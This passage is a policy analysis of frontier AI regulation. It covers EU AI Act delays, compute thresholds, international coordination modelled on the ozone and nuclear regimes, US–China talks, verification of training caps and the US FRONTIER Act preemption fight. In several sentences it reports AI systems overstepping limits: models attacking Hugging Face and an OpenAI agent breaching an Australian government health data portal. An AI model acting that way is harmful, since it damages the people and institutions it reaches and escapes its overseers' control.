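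The delay will have effects after 2027, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the old timetable, but could stay exempt indefinitely under the new one. Many exemptions may not last, since AI companies revise their products often, though the rule gives companies a reason to call their revisions minor. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

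Legislators voted to change the text, so this was not drift in the strict sense. The opponents of the duties had to act, and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first duties would have started. A fixed starting date can force a decision but cannot guarantee its outcome.

The postponement did not cover duties for frontier models, which the AI Office gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's proposal also gave the AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models. The Omnibus is therefore more a warning about timing than a retreat on frontier AI.

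### Powers to move the threshold

The most direct protection against drift is to let officials update a number without passing a new law. For example, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act. The Commission says updates should make sure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", which suggests it would raise the threshold, although it can also lower it.

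The threshold can still drift if the Commission doesn't use this power. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which dated from 2023. Experts and European governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It has some reason to hesitate, because companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Delegated powers also make the few officials who hold them obvious targets for lobbying.

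A scheduled review makes inaction more visible. California's Department of Technology has to recommend new definitions every year, so there is a public record if legislators ignore them. But officials can spend years on recommendations that nobody adopts, and every review gives companies another chance to ask for weaker rules.

### What an index would track

Galvin and Hacker note that policymakers try hard to build automatic updates into policies, such as benefits that rise with inflation. Penalties are easy to index. Europe's maximum fine can rise with a company's worldwide turnover, while California's stays at $1 million however much a developer earns.

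Legislators who want to index a compute threshold would have to choose between lowering it as efficiency improves, so that it keeps covering models of the same capability, and raising it as training runs grow, so that it covers only the largest models. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and assumes that each year efficiency improves by a factor of 3 and the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.5.

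| Years from now | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Threshold that follows the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 2,500. A falling index suits a rule against dangerous abilities, but it would cover more and more ordinary models and depend on a disputed estimate of efficiency. A rising index keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could update it every three months to cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. The drawback is that a model would escape the rule once larger models appeared, even if it was no safer than before. One company could also exempt many of its rivals by training a single enormous model.

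### Triggers based on capability

Legislators could avoid choosing an index by basing a rule on what a model can do, as the AI Act partly does. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Training compute only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. The Act defines them by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

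Developers can fully run a capability test only after they have trained the model, whereas they can estimate compute in advance. A limit on training would therefore still need a compute threshold or some other early sign. Companies can also dispute test results. Quinn Emanuel already expects litigation over the simpler question of whether a model is general enough for the Act's general-purpose duties.

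*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as most useful for a first check, to be followed by a closer evaluation. A legislature could set a low compute threshold that triggers a short test and reserve heavier duties for models that show dangerous abilities. An outdated threshold would then do less harm, but there would have to be enough skilled evaluators to test a growing number of models.

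### Expiry dates

An expiry date of, say, three years is supposed to force a law's supporters and opponents in the legislature to vote on it again, which gives them a chance to correct an outdated threshold. But an expiry date may not force a vote. Presidents used emergency powers to keep American export controls going for 17 years after the main statute lapsed.

Expiry dates also put limits at risk, because the industry would only have to block a renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal. Legislators could reverse this by putting the expiry date on an exemption instead. For example, a law could exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations for two years, then lower the threshold to 10²⁵ unless the legislature voted to keep it at 10²⁶. Developers would then need new legislation to preserve their exemption, and supporters of the limit would only have to block it.

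## Joining national rules without a single treaty

Even a national limit that legislators keep up to date applies only within that country's borders. Developers can move their training abroad, and a government that restrains its own companies has to worry about what its rivals do. A single treaty could in principle address both problems, but President Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The gradual alternative is to connect national rules until together they work as an international limit.

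### Ways to connect national rules

The easiest step is for governments to adopt the same compute threshold and report form. A developer could then file the same report in America and Europe, and officials could compare developers across borders. Governments can do this by copying each other, as New York and Illinois copied California. But these shared rules would only require developers to report, not limit what they build.

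Governments can also accept each other's audits. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work toward relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. They began to do so only in 2017, because each side first had to confirm that the other's inspectors were strict enough. European regulators could one day accept the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, though developers might then look for the most lenient auditor in any participating country.

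Governments whose companies make something scarce can form a supplier group and agree on common conditions for exporting it. Advanced AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories, and Dutch and Japanese machines. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after the United States did, each under its own law and without a treaty.

A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate foreign companies without their governments' consent by making compliance a condition of sale. The EU's duties apply to any provider that offers a model there, wherever it trained the model. However, a provider can avoid these duties by keeping the model out of the EU, and can still use it at home.

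The last method is a framework agreement, in which governments accept a general goal and a procedure for adding specific duties later through agreements called protocols. The Council of Europe already has something like this for AI. It was still considering a legal framework when *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) surveyed the field, and governments began signing its convention in September 2024. The convention is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training, and China has not signed it.

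### The ozone agreements

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments could not agree on cuts, so in March 1985 they signed a framework agreement that required none. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

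| Year | Agreement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, data exchange and a procedure for protocols |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A freeze on five CFCs, then a cut of half; a freeze on three halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | London amendment and adjustments | An end to CFCs by 2000 in richer countries; a fund to help poorer ones |
| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment and adjustments | An earlier end to CFCs, by 1996; controls on HCFCs, a common substitute |
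| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cuts of more than 80% in HFCs over about three decades |

Companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore extended an ozone treaty to protect the climate.

The Montreal Protocol makes it easy to tighten limits on substances it already covers. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can vote to speed up cuts, and the decision binds every party without new ratification. Adding a substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company gained little by moving to one of them. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply.

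This change was gradual, but it took place within treaties from the start. The Vienna Convention required no cuts, but it gave governments a place to negotiate them, and the delegates there called for a CFC protocol with a target date of 1987. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none.

The industry also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but it accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop production. It had studied possible substitutes, and limits on the cheaper old chemicals would create a market for them. By 2016 companies had replacements for HFCs too, and much of the American industry supported the Kigali Amendment.

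AI developers have no equivalent product. A cap on training larger models need not destroy their current revenue, because they could still sell access to existing models. But a narrower or safer system might not earn as much as the better models investors expect.

Scientists can also check compliance with ozone rules from a distance by measuring gases in the atmosphere, but this method cannot detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and emissions fell.

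### The nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. They agreed on guidelines, published in 1978, which each government applied through its own export licences. A buyer had to promise peaceful use and accept safeguards on what it bought. Under safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

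A buyer could still run an uninspected plant next to an inspected one. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all of a country's nuclear material. Congress made them a condition of American exports in 1978, but several other suppliers kept selling without them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of a weapons programme Iraq had hidden, and the suppliers' group held its first full meeting since the late 1970s. In 1992, 14 years after Congress acted, the group's members adopted the same condition for new supply.

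The new condition alone would not have exposed Iraq's programme. Iraq had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but inspectors mostly checked what a government declared. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, take environmental samples and ask about a country's whole nuclear fuel cycle. Each country has to accept it separately, and more than 140 have done so.

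The suppliers' group has no treaty of its own, but it relied heavily on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and suppliers may export nuclear goods to them only under safeguards. The IAEA, founded in 1957, already employed inspectors. The group's guidelines extended these arrangements to some suppliers and buyers outside the treaty and made licensing rules more consistent.

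Reactor makers could also tolerate the rules. They could still sell ordinary power reactors and fuel to customers who accepted inspections, and common conditions made it harder for foreign competitors to undercut them. They mostly risked losing sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs and were a small part of the business.

The rules still had gaps. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan arranged for centrifuge parts to be made in Malaysia, which was outside the group. In 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope condition under American pressure, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

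A chip suppliers' group modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group could limit buyers in third countries, but it would do much less to limit the United States or China. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate in the 1970s because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the group's guidelines left their own arsenals alone. They had to negotiate separate arms control agreements to restrain each other.

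### Where AI stands

National testing institutes have the closest working relationship. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, but not China. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, reports that the members have published a document on good evaluation practice. Shared methods would make it easier for members to recognise one another's tests, but the network cannot require developers to undergo testing.

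The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they follow the code. Their reports therefore already have a matching format, but companies take part voluntarily and the OECD does not verify their answers.

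In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can impose duties. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Given Trump's position, the two leading AI powers do not agree on where to negotiate.

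### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China tried direct talks in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations did not match. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

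Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, at a White House summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments' announcements match closely, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). That difference may not matter for an incident channel, but a limit on AI would need an agreed definition.

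On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

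TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that VOA found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Even if the understanding exists as reported, it would restrict one military use of AI and would not limit training.

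The incident channel has more potential as a foundation, partly because it depends on national rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and they probably need technical staff to run the channel. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Such incidents already cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

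The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents, and California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. An American official could therefore learn of an incident too late to warn Beijing, or never learn of it. A stronger US reporting law would make the channel more useful without a new agreement with China.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most U.S.-China relations will allow. He told a panel that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Dialogue may still help each government understand the risks, but on this view neither will soon accept a limit that might freeze the current ranking.

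### Too many bodies

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a surplus of institutions without authority harms international AI governance more than a lack of institutions does. He calls the system a regime complex, meaning that several institutions deal with the same issue and none ranks above the others. Each has a reason to issue another declaration to show that it matters. By 2019, researchers had counted 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles. As declarations multiply without enforcement, governments and companies learn that they can sign one and carry on as before.

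Floridi separates soft law (non-binding rules) that prepares for binding law from soft law that substitutes for it. He looks for four signs of preparation: an expiry date or review, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. By this test, he judges the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summit declarations to be substitutes. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles, which have a peer review process and influenced the EU's AI Act.

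His test helps to explain why the 1985 Vienna convention led to cuts. The convention was binding rather than soft law, but it also required governments to share data, and the delegates set a target date for a protocol with cuts. The US–China dialogue does slightly better on the test than the summit declarations, because its next exchange is scheduled and it might produce some incident reports. But the September announcements did not present it as preparation for a binding agreement.

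Floridi may judge the Seoul summit of May 2024 too harshly. Leading developers promised there to publish safety frameworks, and the following year California's SB 53 required large developers to do so, though the promise did not necessarily cause the law. A declaration can therefore help produce binding rules in a single state even if no treaty follows.

He also warns more broadly about complacency. Politicians can answer a demand for binding rules by pointing to the panels and summits they already support, and campaigners have to spend their limited time attending these. Companies also gain, because they can choose among jurisdictions and standards. If he is right, joining a new international body could make a limit less likely unless the body has a definite task.

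### Gradual building against one treaty

Other scholars view regime complexes more favourably. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of climate institutions could adapt more easily than one comprehensive regime and let countries cooperate where they were ready to. The same reasoning applies to AI. A handful of countries could agree on chip licences, a larger group could share test methods, and almost every country could join an incident network. If one failed, the rest could continue. But Stix warns of path dependence here too, since a badly designed early body could hold back later ones.

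People who favour a single treaty see three weaknesses in this approach. Parallel rules alone do not let rivals check whether the others are complying. Countries that stay out can attract developers, much as data centres in Southeast Asia attracted Chinese customers. And building rules gradually may take too long. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, which was quick for diplomacy. If training efficiency tripled every year over the same period, a fixed compute threshold would end up about sixteen times too high.

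A single treaty may be even slower. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, signed in 1996, has not entered into force after thirty years because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Supplier groups and trade restrictions can also reduce relocation without every country joining, if outsiders need the chips or the market badly enough. Of the three, the doubt about rivals is the hardest for parallel rules to address.

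### What mutual verification adds

Suppose two rival countries both forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each has a regulator that inspects only its own developers. The table gives the value of each outcome to country A on an arbitrary scale. Country B faces the same choices.

| | B keeps its cap | B secretly breaks its cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its cap | 4 | 0 |
| A secretly breaks its cap | 5 | 2 |

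Both countries do better if both keep their caps than if both break them. But A gains by breaking its cap whatever B does: it gets 5 instead of 4 if B keeps its cap, and 2 instead of 0 if B breaks it. Domestic regulators do not solve this, because a government that wants to cheat can tell its own regulator to ignore violations. B therefore has no good reason to believe A's law and published reports.

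Now suppose that each country admits the other's inspectors, who have an 80% chance of discovering a secret run early enough for their own country to resume training. Both then end up racing, which is worth 2 to each. If B keeps its cap, A can expect this much from cheating:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6

This is less than the 4 A gets by keeping its cap, so A no longer gains by cheating when B keeps its own. If B cheats and A doesn't, A gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, instead of the 0 it would get without inspections. That is still below the 2 A would get by cheating too, so A does better by keeping its cap only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above about 22%. Without inspections, A would do better by cheating however confident it was in B.

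Inspections don't have to be perfect either. With these values, a country does worse by cheating against one that keeps its cap if the chance of detection is above one in three. A larger benefit from winning the race would raise that threshold, and a country that thought the winner would gain a permanent advantage might demand near-certain detection.

Inspectors could look for the chips a developer would need. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors could compare suppliers' shipment records with the chips on site and check samples of the computing logs. But a developer could hide 29,000 chips among those doing ordinary work in a large data centre, so satellite photographs would not be enough. Inspectors would need to go inside, where they might also see trade secrets and military projects.

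Admitting inspectors would take an agreement between the two governments, though perhaps not a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in an interim agreement that Congress approved by joint resolution, which takes a simple majority in each chamber. Both sides relied on their own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. They did not agree to regular inspections at each other's missile sites until 1987, whereas a cap on training would probably need them from the start.

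## How opponents of limits use the same moves

An international limit built from national rules can last only as long as those rules do. In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers are mostly state laws, and opponents have been trying to override them since 2025. They first tried one large measure, which failed, and then turned to smaller steps. Several of these steps are layering or conversion, just as the steps toward limits are.

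### From one moratorium to many small steps

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because the moratorium would have restrained every state, it gave all its opponents the same target. Advocates of limits face the same difficulty with a treaty.

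The Trump administration carried on without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, the president told the Justice Department to set up a team of lawyers solely to contest state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that states whose laws the administration judges "onerous" also lose access to some of a federal broadband programme's money. Congress created that programme to extend internet access, so using it to discourage AI laws is conversion. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

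The FTC may convert an old power too. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state AI laws that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as replying that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement isn't binding, so it would mainly support lawsuits and worry state legislators. The FTC might use the same consumer-protection mandate against a developer that breaks its safety promises, so the mandate's breadth is useful to both sides.

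The easiest step for opponents was a letter against a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature. The bill was much like California's law, with public safety plans and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The president has no formal vote in Utah, so this was the kind of informal veto that Mahoney and Thelen include in their definition. The veto may not last, because Fiefia unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to bring the bill back.

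### Colorado rewrites its law

Opponents of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, got it replaced before any court had ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

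The suits were probably not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it. But a state that faces years of litigation and may lose broadband money has reason to give way early, even if it expects to win. Because no court ruled, other states still don't know whether the Justice Department's arguments would succeed, and that uncertainty may deter them too.

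### The FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can override state laws with much certainty. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to the preemption (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the preemption.

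The sponsors split up the draft and on 23 July introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It sets three tiers, and each also carries the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
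|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have an annual audit of compliance; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months |

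The bill is stricter in several respects than the state laws it copies. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. The verifier also has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises.

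However, safeguards count as "good enough" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. On a simple expected-value reading, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. A developer could therefore justify enormous risks by forecasting large enough benefits.

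The bill also contains a real limit, as the commerce secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The suspension would therefore end after at most 135 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Inaction favours the developer here, unlike under a default trigger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

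Two other clauses in the bill would make later limits harder to impose. The first would let a new under secretary raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The under secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower the threshold, so the rule would drift in the industry's favour and officials could not correct it even if they noticed. The second would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Agencies could still act on other grounds, such as deception, but they could no longer convert an old statute to this purpose.

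### From a ceiling to a floor

The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. A court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still have enforced general laws, protected children and regulated companies that use AI, and attorneys general who opted in could have sued under the federal act. States would therefore have kept a role in enforcement but lost most of their power to write rules on frontier risk.

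The clause on audits is broader than its title suggests, covering any requirement that a developer get approval to train or release a model, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out conditional permission by a state, the step at which limits begin. Oddly, a flat state cap on the size of training runs might survive, since it is not obviously a matter of disclosure, auditing or reporting.

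Timing was another problem. If the July version had become law on 1 March 2027, its bar on state duties would have applied at once, because the clause has no later starting date. The Commerce Department would have had until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have had until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For up to a year, no American law would have required a safety framework. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

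The gap could even have become permanent. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the reporting rules as compelled speech, states might still be unable to replace them. A sentence voiding both the preemption and the federal duties if either is struck down would solve this.

On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a new summary that made the federal act a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. The act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

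Courts would still have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than a 72-hour deadline. Penalties are harder to compare. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million for a violation, while the July bill allows $1 million for each day a violation continues, so New York's fine is larger only if the violation lasts less than three days.

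A floor would suit people who want limits, because states could keep adding to it, but it would also remove much of what the industry stood to gain from the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could probably pass her version through a Democratic House. In the Senate, it would need at least four Republicans to end debate, and President Trump has asked for a light national standard. The ceiling gave some Republicans a reason to accept the emergency power, so removing the ceiling could lose the bill the votes it needs.

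### The White House accord

The White House audit accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has no legal force. This voluntary layer could lead to a binding one or substitute for it.

The accord could lead to a binding rule because audits are expensive to begin. A company that already pays an auditor loses little if the law requires one, and it may want competitors that did not sign to face the same duty. Illinois will also need experienced auditors by 2028. The accord names actors and provides for monitoring, so it does fairly well on those parts of Floridi's test of whether soft law prepares for binding law. But President Trump presented it as self-policing, which suggests it is a substitute for binding law, and a company that disliked its auditor's findings could withdraw.

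The accord cannot give the industry everything it wants, however, because a voluntary promise does not override state law. Companies that want a single rulebook still have to bargain with Congress. There, opponents of regulation can cite the accord to argue that audits are already happening, while supporters can argue that the companies have shown audits to be feasible.

### The case for one rulebook

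Companies have reasonable arguments for a national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example of conflicting requirements: online safety laws that make services check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He also warned that states may define AI products differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his view that such conflicts cost small businesses most and may lead some to leave a state.

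Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An accident with a model trained in California could hurt people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Alan Butler of EPIC replied to Schruers that Congress could adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

The argument about small firms is weak when applied to frontier laws, which exempt nearly every small firm. It is stronger when applied to laws on chatbots, hiring or children's safety, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place, so companies would get little relief from the conflicts Schruers described.

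In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue Wagener expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If the laws slowed adoption half as much, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion, and if they didn't slow it at all, to about $39 billion.

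Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the supposed savings would have to come from laws that affect many businesses, because a reporting duty for a few frontier developers can hardly delay a hospital or bank that wants to use AI. So even if Wagener's assumptions are right, $600 billion is a poor estimate of what the FRONTIER Act would save.

### What the election money bought

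Two networks of political groups fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

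*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, the article notes, so the group's 85% success rate may show only that it backed people who would have won anyway. Both networks spent mainly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

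The industry's clearest victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone does not explain the result. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

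Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. On the other side, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original act, both won House seats with Public First's help.

The industry still has plenty of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $54 million every 40 minutes in 2026. Public opinion constrains the industry more. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores as calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

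The industry also lost in Connecticut, where CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it. Along with the 99–1 vote in the Senate, this suggests that companies are not strong enough to remove state laws at will. They may still be strong enough to stop a federal limit. Congress has not yet had to vote on one, and without a new statute the companies remain free to train whatever they like. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes.

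### Why some developers ask for rules

Some developers now say they want binding rules. They may disagree among themselves, or they may all want rules that suit them.

The disagreement is real at least in that Anthropic and OpenAI's president have put tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides. Two trade groups supported the June draft, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from groups that represent the industry. Other businesses have their own interests. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

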